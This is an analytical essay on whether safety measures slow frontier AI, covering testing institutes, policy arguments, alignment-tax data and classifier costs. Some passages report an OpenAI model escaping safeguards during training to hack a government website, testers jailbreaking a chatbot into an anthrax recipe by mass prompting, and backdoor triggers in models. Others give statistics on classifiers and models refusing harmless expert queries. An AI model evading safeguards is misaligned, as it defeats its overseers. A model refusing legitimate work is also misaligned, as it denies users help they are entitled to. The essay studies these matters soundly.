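# Do Innovation and Safety Trade Off in Frontier AI, and Can Public-Private Partnerships Reconcile Them?

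## Frontier AI and the dispute over speed and safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them and sell them as chatbots, coding tools and agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The abilities that make these models useful can also do harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who attack it. Governments, companies and researchers therefore disagree about how fast frontier AI should advance and what precautions its makers should take.

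Both sides of the dispute use "innovation" and "safety" broadly. Innovation covers new or better AI capabilities and products, and their adoption. It can vary in direction as well as speed, since the same effort can go into a better diagnostic tool or a better advertising engine. A safety measure is anything people do to lower the chance or size of harm from an AI system, such as testing, safeguards, security against theft, safety research, or waiting.

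### How companies build a frontier model

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Meta builds large models as well, and so do several Chinese companies, DeepSeek among them. The list is short mainly because of the price of compute, the computing power that goes into a model. Engineers estimate the compute for training with a rule of thumb:

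training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. For each token, the chips perform about two arithmetic operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which take thousands of specialized chips weeks or months to perform.

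Developers pay for this because more compute has reliably produced better models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that more than a decade of evidence now supports these "scaling laws". Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend over $7 trillion on scaling AI in the next five years, according to the Axios article *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026). Compute is also easier to measure than danger, so it appeals to lawmakers who want a rule to cover only the largest models.

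Work on a model starts with pretraining, in which the company runs enormous amounts of text and code through the network and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in predicting what comes next. Safety work can begin at this stage. Staff can filter out material on topics such as growing dangerous pathogens, and they have to guard the weights, because a thief who copies them has the whole model.

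The company then post-trains the model, using worked examples and rewards for good results to teach it to follow instructions, operate software and finish long tasks. The same methods train it to refuse dangerous requests and stay within the limits its users set. At this stage, capability research, which makes models more powerful, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm, draw on the same engineers and chips. Models can also cause harm before they are released. One OpenAI model got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, as the news agency AFP recalled in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October 2026).

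The next step is pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before customers can use it. The company's own staff do most of it. Government testers also do some, as do third-party evaluators, which are outside bodies that test models or audit a company's safety controls. Testers use different methods to measure what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. To measure ability, they often want a version without the safeguards, since a refusal may hide what the model can do. To measure safeguards, they attack the finished product, a practice known as red teaming. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, May 2026) describes four government experts who asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe.

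Agents are harder to test than chatbots. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check and still have made a serious mistake along the way, which a tester will find only by reading every step it took.

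The company then decides whether and how to release the model. It can add filters that block certain requests, or limit early access to a few trusted customers. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. After a release, staff watch for misuse, repair safeguards and, in a bad case, withdraw the model. A developer cannot withdraw a model released with open weights, because anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards.

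### The government testing bodies

Two public bodies do much of the government testing of frontier models. Neither is a regulator.

The American institute has had three names. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with a presidential order that officials write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Agreements and evaluations from before that change carry the name CAISI.

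The work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has changed less than its new name suggests. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, so all five companies now voluntarily give the center early access to their models. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. The main concerns are cybersecurity, biological threats and chemical weapons.

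But testing is only part of the center's brief. In March, NIST (2026) listed its focus areas, putting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy first, then the adoption of American AI abroad and competition with China, ahead of secure deployment. The center is also small. The Associated Press put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and found that it had no permanent leader and no longer published its reports on how safely particular systems perform. It still issues general guidance, including a NIST draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task, which is open for comment until February 2027.

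An executive order of June 2026 created a separate channel through the National Security Agency. It set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and gave the agency's director the final decision on which models count as "covered frontier models", but the public cannot see the threshold. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers are then to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive it.

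Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government founded Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, and in October the government promised a further £120 million. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. They report these gaps to the company, which tries to fix them and reports back. The institute neither approves nor bans models, as Eastern Eye notes in *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

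Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel access to models and relies on the companies' goodwill. That goodwill was not quite enough in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked the companies to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access only after 17 days. By October it was again evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

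### The main positions

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, made the case against new safety rules soon after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. It argued that AI already saves money and lives and, on the more optimistic forecasts, could raise American output by 8% or even 15% within a decade. Delay would therefore harm people who need self-driving cars, medical tools and better cyber defences. Cato also argued that regulation would fail because China would carry on regardless and anyone can download free models. It warned of regulatory capture, in which companies steer their overseer toward their own interests. Because small firms cannot absorb compliance costs as large ones can, a rule that applies above a certain model size or amount of compute would end up protecting incumbents. Cato would rely mostly on existing law against fraud,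 discrimination and consumer harm.

Cato's contrast between "speculative fears" and tangible benefits has been harder to defend since AI agents broke into real systems in 2026, but its point about downloadable models has become stronger. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. At least for hacking, a rule that binds only frontier companies delays the spread of dangerous capabilities for less time as that gap narrows.

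Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that safety and speed conflict, and would give up speed. He left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He told Mills that he does not believe companies can scale AI safely. He thinks they should stop using their vast computing power to improve models, which would force a slowdown, and that the people scaling AI "are doing something wrong". His position depends on how likely and how large the harm is, since people who think a catastrophe is unlikely will be less willing to give up years of progress to avoid it.

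Amodei also thinks the conflict is real, but he draws a milder conclusion. He writes that regulation makes products less dangerous but can reduce their benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to strike the right balance. He accepts these drawbacks for frontier models, which he compares to aircraft. For inventions that AI will help produce, such as new drugs, he worries more that regulators will be too slow. A person can therefore want stricter rules for the models and looser ones for their products, which is one reason the debate doesn't divide simply into supporters and opponents of regulation.

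Others think innovation and safety mostly do not conflict. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, hold this view for emerging economies, where they see safety as a condition of lasting innovation.

The fourth position focuses on how society adapts to AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well accelerate drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to remove such bottlenecks, a group in which they count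 many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. They disagree equally with people who treat today's professions and procedures as fixed. They regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

If they are right, a few extra weeks of testing before a release should do society fairly little harm, because hospitals and firms will take far longer than that to put the model to use. The developer may still lose customers in those weeks. The reasoning weakens if AI starts doing AI research by itself, since each delay would then also delay the models that come after. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and are trying to measure it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote.

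### How the argument moved, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 public debate favored safety. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of frontier models, and President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. By 2025 the emphasis had shifted. President Trump rescinded the order, the Paris summit celebrated investment, and the Commerce Department, when it launched CAISI, complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". Even Anthropic asked for little more than transparency at the time, arguing that nobody yet knew what a stricter rule should target. Mythos and the break-ins by AI agents came next. In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory testing, and by August OpenAI had asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI. In September Amodei called on governments to "pace the frontier", and at the end of that month six companies signed a voluntary White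 House accord on audits and outside evaluation (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Fear of what the models can do explains some of this change, and commercial interest may explain some too, since a requirement that binds everyone can benefit the companies best able to meet it.

These appeals for government help leave two questions. The first is whether safety measures slow frontier AI, and if so, whose progress they slow and by how much. The second concerns public-private partnerships, which are lasting arrangements in which a government and companies share work, resources or risk toward an agreed public goal. Can they improve safety without slowing development?

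## What it means for safety and innovation to trade off

Two goods trade off when people can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. Safety and innovation trade off for a company that wastes no time or money, because it can put more into one only by taking from the other. A company that does waste time or money can cut the waste and put the savings into safety, innovation or both.

### The possibility curve

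Economists show this with a possibility curve, which plots the most innovation a company could achieve at each level of safety, given its resources and knowledge. A company below the curve can become safer without giving up any innovation. A company on a downward-sloping part of the curve must give up some innovation to become a little safer, and the steeper the slope, the more it must give up.

An invented example shows both situations. A finished model has eight serious faults, and every five weeks of new testing finds half of those that remain. Two government agencies each require the same ten-week test, one after the other. The first test brings the faults down from eight to two, and the second repeats it and finds nothing new.

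| Arrangement | Weeks before release | Serious faults left |
|---|---|---|
| Both agencies run the same test | 20 | 2 |
| The agencies share one test | 10 | 2 |
| Shared test, then 5 weeks of new tests | 15 | 1 |
| Shared test, then 10 weeks of new tests | 20 | 0.5 on average |

Sharing the test saves ten weeks with no loss of safety, because the original arrangement was below the curve. After that, any gain in safety takes extra time, and each further gain takes longer. Removing one more fault takes five weeks, and the next five weeks remove only half a fault on average. The company may still think the extra testing is worth the delay.

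The second test is a waste only because it is identical to the first. If the agencies used different methods, the second test might catch what the first missed, and merging them would make the model less safe. Anyone who claims that reviews can be merged without loss of safety therefore has to show that the reviews duplicate each other.

Companies can get stuck below the curve even when everyone is sensible. Neither agency in the example can remove the duplication alone without giving up its own check. Bargaining can have a similar effect. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a company that builds a general-purpose model bargaining over revenue with a specialist that adapts it. For some parameter values, a penalty for too little openness leaves both better off than the deal they would strike on their own. The gains are the two firms' payoffs, so the result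 shows how a rule can remove waste but does not directly measure safety.

New knowledge can also move the curve itself. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI to do this by taking over compliance work. AI agents could run safety tests, watch for incidents, write reports and correspond with regulators. The two generally disagree about how much to regulate, but both accept that regulation and innovation often conflict. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do enough of the compliance work cheaply. This would protect small firms from early costs, but a dangerous model could arrive before the rule takes effect. Automation also would not shorten a fixed waiting period. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, acknowledges in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*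 that difficult trade-offs remain for now.

### Direction, time and who pays

People who disagree about the trade-off are often measuring different things, some the rate of innovation and others its direction. The European Union's AI Act bans systems intended to manipulate people. If the engineers who would have built them write medical software instead, the rate of innovation may hardly change even though its direction does. But a ban doesn't guarantee that the engineers will move to more beneficial work. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that market incentives, like rules, steer technology, and they warn that overly strong regulation reduces experimentation.

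*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) asks whether harmful inventions deserve to be called innovation. That is a fair question about what society should value, but it can't settle whether safety slows AI down, because counting only harmless products as innovation removes the trade-off by definition.

The answer also depends on the time period. O'Keefe and Frazier separate compliance costs, such as the wages of people who write reports, from opportunity costs, which are what the company would have gained from the best alternative use of the same resources. Opportunity costs are harder to see and can compound. Suppose a company's models improve by 20% a year, and a new duty takes up enough researchers' time to cut that to 19%. The difference is hardly noticeable after one year, but after ten years the models are about 8% worse than they would have been. Benefits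 can compound too, if early safety research makes every later model easier to test.

Finally, a cost to the company may be much larger or smaller than the cost to society. Imagine that a month of testing would lose a company $30 million in sales. Most of its customers would buy from a rival, so society would lose only $5 million. The test would prevent $20 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear $4 million. Skipping the test would therefore leave the company $26 million better off and society $15 million worse off. Because of this gap, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of the race between developers, separates the danger a company imposes on others from its other reasons for hurrying or holding back.

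### Three claims behind "no trade-off"

At a Fortune conference in London, Lord Holmes of Richmond, the legislator behind a British AI safety bill, called the supposed choice between regulation and innovation "complete nonsense". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that well-designed regulation can deliver both safety and innovation. These claims can mean at least three things, each of which needs very different evidence.

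The universal claim is that no safety measure reduces innovation, so a single counterexample refutes it. The selective claim is that some safety measures don't reduce innovation. This is easy to establish because one example proves it, but it matters little until someone shows how much safety such measures provide. The repayment claim is that a package of measures, taken as a whole, reduces innovation at first and later adds back at least as much as it took away. Defending this claim requires a forecast, a period over which to count, and a decision about whose innovation counts.

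Fixing a bug that makes a model both unsafe and unreliable improves safety and the product together. When the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it explained that unreliable models could cause dangerous accidents and would also be hard to use wherever the margin for error is small. Engineers still have to spend time on the fix, but a more useful model can be worth that time. This example supports the selective claim but adds little to the case for regulation, since a company already has a commercial reason to fix a product that fails its customers.

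Safety and innovation trade off when a model's hazardous knowledge is also useful. If a company removes what its model knows about breaking into software, defenders lose that help along with attackers. The company can instead keep the ability and offer it only to trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Those customers still benefit, but someone has to check them, and honest people outside the group go without.

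A pause is a clearer counterexample to the repayment claim. If every company stopped training more powerful models for six months, those models would probably arrive later. The delay might be shorter than six months, because researchers could keep developing ideas and engineers could improve products built on existing models. Some people, including Daniel Kokotajlo, would gladly accept this delay, but they would still be trading innovation for safety. To satisfy the claim, a pause would have to produce something that later speeds up progress, or prevent an even longer interruption.

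An early delay that prevents a later ban could do that. Suppose a company spends ten extra weeks on testing, which lowers the chance of an accident that would lead the government to ban new models for two years. If the chance falls from 15% to 3%, the expected saving is 12% of 104 weeks, or about 12.5 weeks, which is more than the delay. If it falls only to 10%, the expected saving is about five weeks, which is less than the delay. The delay breaks even if the chance falls by a little under ten percentage points. Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, so people who use this argument need to show their estimates. They also need to say who gains, because the cautious company bears the whole delay while all its rivals share the benefit.

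### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, deny that safer AI must mean slower AI. They want governments to keep their options open by avoiding heavy rules for now while building the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear.

They assume a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. They don't defend this forecast. Their argument doesn't require such an early arrival to be likely, because if the stakes are that high, even a modest chance justifies a lot of preparation.

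Their next premise is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what dangers and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them. This is why they hold back on detailed rules. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, legislators would have needed to pass another one to lower the threshold.

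Winter and Bullock then argue that a technology with such large military uses will inevitably come under some government oversight. They compare it to nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would leave to the free market. The comparison is a persuasive reason to expect government involvement, but it doesn't establish how much would be wise. "Some" oversight could mean anything from an annual report to a licence for every model.

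The argument depends mostly on the premise that competent oversight takes years to build. Agencies have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design powers that are both lawful and flexible. If they start only when the danger is obvious, they may be too late, or may rush out harsh, clumsy rules. Winter and Bullock would therefore start now with reporting and transparency duties, whistleblower protections, government testing, better security at the companies, and hiring.

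The plan could still slow AI down even if all four premises were true. The argument also depends on these early steps having almost no effect on innovation, and Winter and Bullock reach that conclusion partly by leaving out the financial cost. They expect taxpayers to bear that cost and would have governments spend almost without limit. Given what is at stake, they would accept even a 95% chance of wasting the money.

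Public money is an extra resource, so it can push the possibility curve outward. That may well be worthwhile, but safety still has a cost, because taxpayers give up something that appears on neither axis. Money also can't quickly produce more people who understand frontier models. An expert who joins a government testing team is no longer available for other work, and Winter and Bullock themselves note that Britain's AI Security Institute treats hiring researchers from frontier companies as a measure of its success.

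Reporting duties also burden companies. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, and later abandoned, would have required a company to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and every computing cluster above a certain size, that it planned for the next six months. Winter and Bullock describe the rule as requiring about five companies to send one email every few months, but after that email the department would have sent each company questions about security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of safety tests, with 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one.

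The department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and the number of companies at between zero and 15. That comes to about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five, which is roughly half of one employee's working year. The technology trade association CCIA, in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), called quarterly reports too heavy a burden and asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. Rinehart (2025), in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, warns that AI rules could cost businesses billions of dollars across the economy and that official estimates are notoriously unreliable. His warning matters more for laws that reach thousands of firms. Even if the department's figure were ten times too low, five frontier companies would each need only about five full-time employees to comply.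 The work would take more than "one email", but Winter and Bullock are right that it would be small for companies of this size.

A more serious worry is what governments will do with the information and staff they gain. Winter and Bullock discuss the objection that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that the powers to collect information and hire experts are not easily abused. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, and cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company over a contract. In July, Bullock (2026) restated the case and conceded that he could not rule out abuse, but he expected companies to prefer competent, targeted rules if the public ever demanded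 regulation.

This reply is stronger if regulation is coming anyway. In that case, a better-informed government will probably write better rules, and preparation saves companies trouble. Otherwise, preparation could make regulation more likely. A report on every large training run planned for the next six months would help officials understand the industry, but they could also use it to decide which runs to stop. Preparation therefore burdens innovation with the risk that officials will misuse what they have built, as well as with hours of paperwork.

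### Cheap records and small public models

In *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026), Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, looks for low-cost safety in procedural rules, which tell an AI system's maker what to record or disclose. The paper distinguishes these from substantive rules, which set conditions that the system must meet. A substantive rule such as a human oversight requirement can be expensive, and others can exclude whole techniques. Under a procedural rule, the company can build what it likes as long as it documents how the system performs and how it was tested.

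Herbosch thinks these records bring large benefits relative to their cost. Someone whom an AI system has injured or unfairly rejected for a job has to prove what went wrong inside software that even its makers may be unable to explain. Records provide evidence, which makes existing liability and discrimination laws easier to use. They also keep regulators informed as models improve. A similar American requirement would add less cost for American companies that sell in Europe, since they may already have to document their models under the AI Act.

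Herbosch's argument is strongest for harms that end in a lawsuit and weaker for catastrophes, because a company can carefully document a dangerous ability and release the model anyway. He would add a few narrow substantive standards, but those bring back the burdens he wants to avoid. Critics also dispute that keeping records is cheap. New York's RAISE Act, which Herbosch praises, requires developers to keep testing records. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the free-market think tank AEI, questions why a company whose safeguards work should have to keep these records for five years, and criticizes supporters of such laws for playing down the cost of compliance.

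Herbosch calls his approach a "Pareto principle", meaning the 80-20 rule that a small share of the effort often produces most of the result. But he also calls the rules he wants "Pareto optimal", which to an economist means that one thing can't be improved without making another worse. Such rules would be on the possibility curve, where safety and innovation do trade off. His evidence fits the 80-20 rule better. It gives regulators a reason to start with record-keeping, but doesn't show what they should do once they have adopted the cheap measures.

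In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) aim to shift the trade-off curve. They would require any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many weights, and the company would train it on the same data and then teach it to imitate the large model. Outside researchers could study the analog freely, and the company could apply their discoveries to the original.

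The plan works only if safety methods carry over from small models to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment on models that contained a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Researchers almost disabled the trigger in a model with 0.5 billion weights by adding a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. When they adapted the vector to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. In other work, steering vectors from models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights worked in a model with 8 billion.

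These results are encouraging, but the largest jump in size is eightfold. Under the proposal, the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times larger than its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues admit that large models may behave in ways that small ones never do, and that research on this is at an early stage.

They put the cost of an analog with 8 billion weights at $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Most of that pays for 5,700 hours of chip time to train the analog from scratch. That looks like far too little time if the analog must learn from the same data as the original. By the usual rule of thumb, training 8 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a generous assumption for 2025, would complete only about 2 × 10²² in 5,700 hours. The training bill would be more than 20 times higher, at around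 $1.6 million, although a design that uses only some of its weights for each token would be cheaper. The total would be closer to 2% of a frontier training budget than to 0.1%, which is still affordable but not trivial.

The analog could also do harm. Like any open-weight model, it could not be recalled once released, and attackers could practise on it before attacking the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security check before release and limit the analog's abilities. But a closer resemblance to the original makes an analog more useful to both safety researchers and attackers.

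### Which claim each argument needs

None of these authors needs the universal claim. LawAI acknowledges in its summary of *Radical Optionality* (2026) that some safety measures do hinder innovation. Winter and Bullock need the selective claim, along with evidence that the measures that barely hinder innovation provide a worthwhile amount of safety. They also make a repayment claim when they say that preparation will spare companies clumsier rules later, and supporting it requires the same kind of estimate as in the case of the delay that prevents a ban. Bullock's advice to stop seeing security and innovation as conflicting priorities goes further than either claim allows, because some measures can hinder innovation even if others don't.

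Herbosch needs only a weaker form of the selective claim, that some measures impose little burden compared with the good they do. The difference between a small burden and none hardly matters for a single measure, but it starts to matter when legislators pass dozens of them, each with its own forms and deadlines.

The argument by Upadhyay and colleagues depends on the repayment claim. The company pays for the analog and accepts some risk, so outside researchers have to provide better safety tools and faster progress in return. Even then, the curve in Upadhyay and colleagues' diagram moves outward but still slopes down. O'Keefe and Frazier don't rely on any of the three claims, because they accept that the trade-off exists and expect AI to make it less severe.

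## What safety measures cost an AI company

Safety measures can weaken a model, increase the computing needed for each answer, annoy honest customers with refusals, delay a release, or take up chips that the company would otherwise use to build its next model. Researchers have measured lost ability and false refusals fairly well. They know much less about delay, although much of the political argument is about it.

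### The alignment tax

The "alignment tax" is the ability a model loses when its makers train it to behave safely and follow human intentions. The term became common around 2022, when OpenAI used human ratings to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred the new model's answers, but it did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the later training. In the same year, Anthropic found that this kind of training made its small models worse at standard tests and its large ones slightly better, so it was already unclear whether the training reduced ability or improved it.

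*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax exactly for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer:

reasoning tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it

If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero, so this definition leaves out any improvement from the training.

Such improvements do happen. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) varied how strongly alignment shaped the answers of two small models and compared their scores at settings of 0 and 2.

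| Test | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| General knowledge, in Chinese | 47.6 → 48.0 | 81.8 → 80.5 |
| School mathematics | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
| Truthfulness | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

Llama lost about two points in mathematics and nothing elsewhere. Qwen lost almost 17 points in mathematics, which hardly fits the paper's description of the decline as slight. Both models became more truthful, probably because the training rewarded honesty. A company that sells a mathematics tutor built on Qwen would therefore end up with a much weaker product, while one that sells a reference tool might consider the same training an improvement.

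Safety training seems to reduce capability more in reasoning models than in other models. *Safety Tax* (2025) tracked models through reasoning training and then safety training. Reasoning training made them better at hard problems but more likely to give harmful answers. Safety training then reduced the harmful answers, but the models' scores on three reasoning tests fell. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion weights gained less safety than the others, which the paper interprets as the same trade-off.

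These results apply to companies that train a model to reason first and train it for safety in a separate round afterward. Such a company may be below the possibility curve. *SAVeR²* describes a different method, which starts by teaching the model to reason about safety. Engineers then train it on moderately difficult examples, using several rewards that a program can check. This is meant to make the model safer without weakening its general abilities. If methods like this work, part of the tax that researchers measured in 2025 came from crude training.

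### Leaving dangerous material out

A company can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on dual-use biology, which can help people make medicines or weapons, from a model's training data. The model's general abilities did not suffer. It did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and still did badly after 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, meant to restore that knowledge.

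By this measure, the filter caused almost no loss of ability, but a test of general ability can miss a loss in the specialty that the filter removed. A virologist working on a vaccine might well notice that loss, even though most customers never would.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, did something similar with hacking in October 2026. While developing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, it found hacking material in two stages of training, mid-training (between pretraining and post-training) and reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks for rewards). Moonshot removed the material from both, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The finished model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%, according to The Indian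 Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

Moonshot intended most of that drop, so it makes little sense to count the lost hacking ability as a drawback. The company said it did not want to release an open-weight model that would push hacking ability beyond that of any existing model. Users can strip the filters from an open-weight model, so leaving the knowledge out is one of the few safeguards likely to last.

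Some of the drop is still a loss of innovation, because defenders use the same skills as attackers. Moonshot says open models help organisations secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. It also says K3.1 Pro kept its general coding skills. If so, the loss is mostly limited to security work.

The bigger doubt is how much safety Moonshot gained in return. The model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but it still succeeded about four times out of five and beat its predecessor. The higher failure rate will do little to deter an attacker who can try many targets.

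### Checks on every answer

A company that runs its model on its own computers can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and screen how people use it with classifiers, smaller AI programs that look for dangerous requests and answers. Classifiers need extra computing power and sometimes block harmless work.

Anthropic has quickly reduced both the extra compute its safeguards need and the share of harmless queries they refuse. Its first system of this kind, from 2025, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and led it to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the newer system adds about 1% and refuses 0.05%. Most of the compute saving comes from running a very light check on every exchange and a more compute-intensive one only on those that look suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the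 new system uses a fortieth of the compute of a single classifier that reads both sides of every conversation. The new system also stops more attacks.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, takes figures from the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, at most 27% of its compute spending, or about $1.5 billion a quarter, was for paying customers. If classifiers screened every answer, an overhead of 23.7% would cost Anthropic roughly $350 million a quarter, and an overhead of 1% about $15 million.

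### Who gets refused

A safety classifier's average error rate can understate how often it blocks harmless questions from specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its first system wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam, but 26% of those from a much harder test of graduate-level science. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes without becoming easier to fool, so better technology should help. But they also use more compute, so a company may have to choose between refusing more chemists and paying more for each answer.

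*BioFirewall* (2026) asked three of Anthropic's Claude models to screen biological sequences for danger and found large differences in how often they refused the task.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Haiku never refused to engage, but it let every toxin through. The only sequence it turned away was harmless and contained invalid characters. Sonnet and Opus refused toxins at rates too close to tell apart statistically, but Opus refused less than a fifth as many harmless sequences as Sonnet. Sonnet was therefore well below the possibility curve on this task, because Opus was about as cautious and obstructed honest users much less. The refusals also hindered safety work, because a biologist who wants a sequence screened doesn't learn whether it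 is dangerous when the model refuses to examine it.

### Waiting to release

Companies publish little about how many weeks testing adds to a release. The figure would be hard to work out, because some staff can test a model while others prepare the product. Testing delays a release only if it continues after everything else is ready. Government testing can lengthen or shorten that delay, depending on whether it repeats what the company has already done. Anthropic acknowledges in its registration statement that it has delayed releases and limited early access so that its safety measures could keep up, as Gan notes.

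The best-documented example of a delay for safety is Anthropic's Fable 5. The company kept its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 and released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, in June. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had spent the past few months making those safeguards strong enough for a general release. Ordinary customers waited about two months for abilities that a few trusted organisations already had, though some of that time may have gone to other work on the model.

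Anthropic released Fable 5 sooner by accepting more refusals. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. A less capable model, Opus 4.8, answered those queries instead. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes this arrangement as a way to give customers the new abilities sooner in every other field. *Fable before and after*, a test by the coding tool company Kilo, reports that Anthropic said at launch that the weaker model took over in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share would have been far higher for biologists. A company can thus choose between making everyone wait and giving some customers a worse product.

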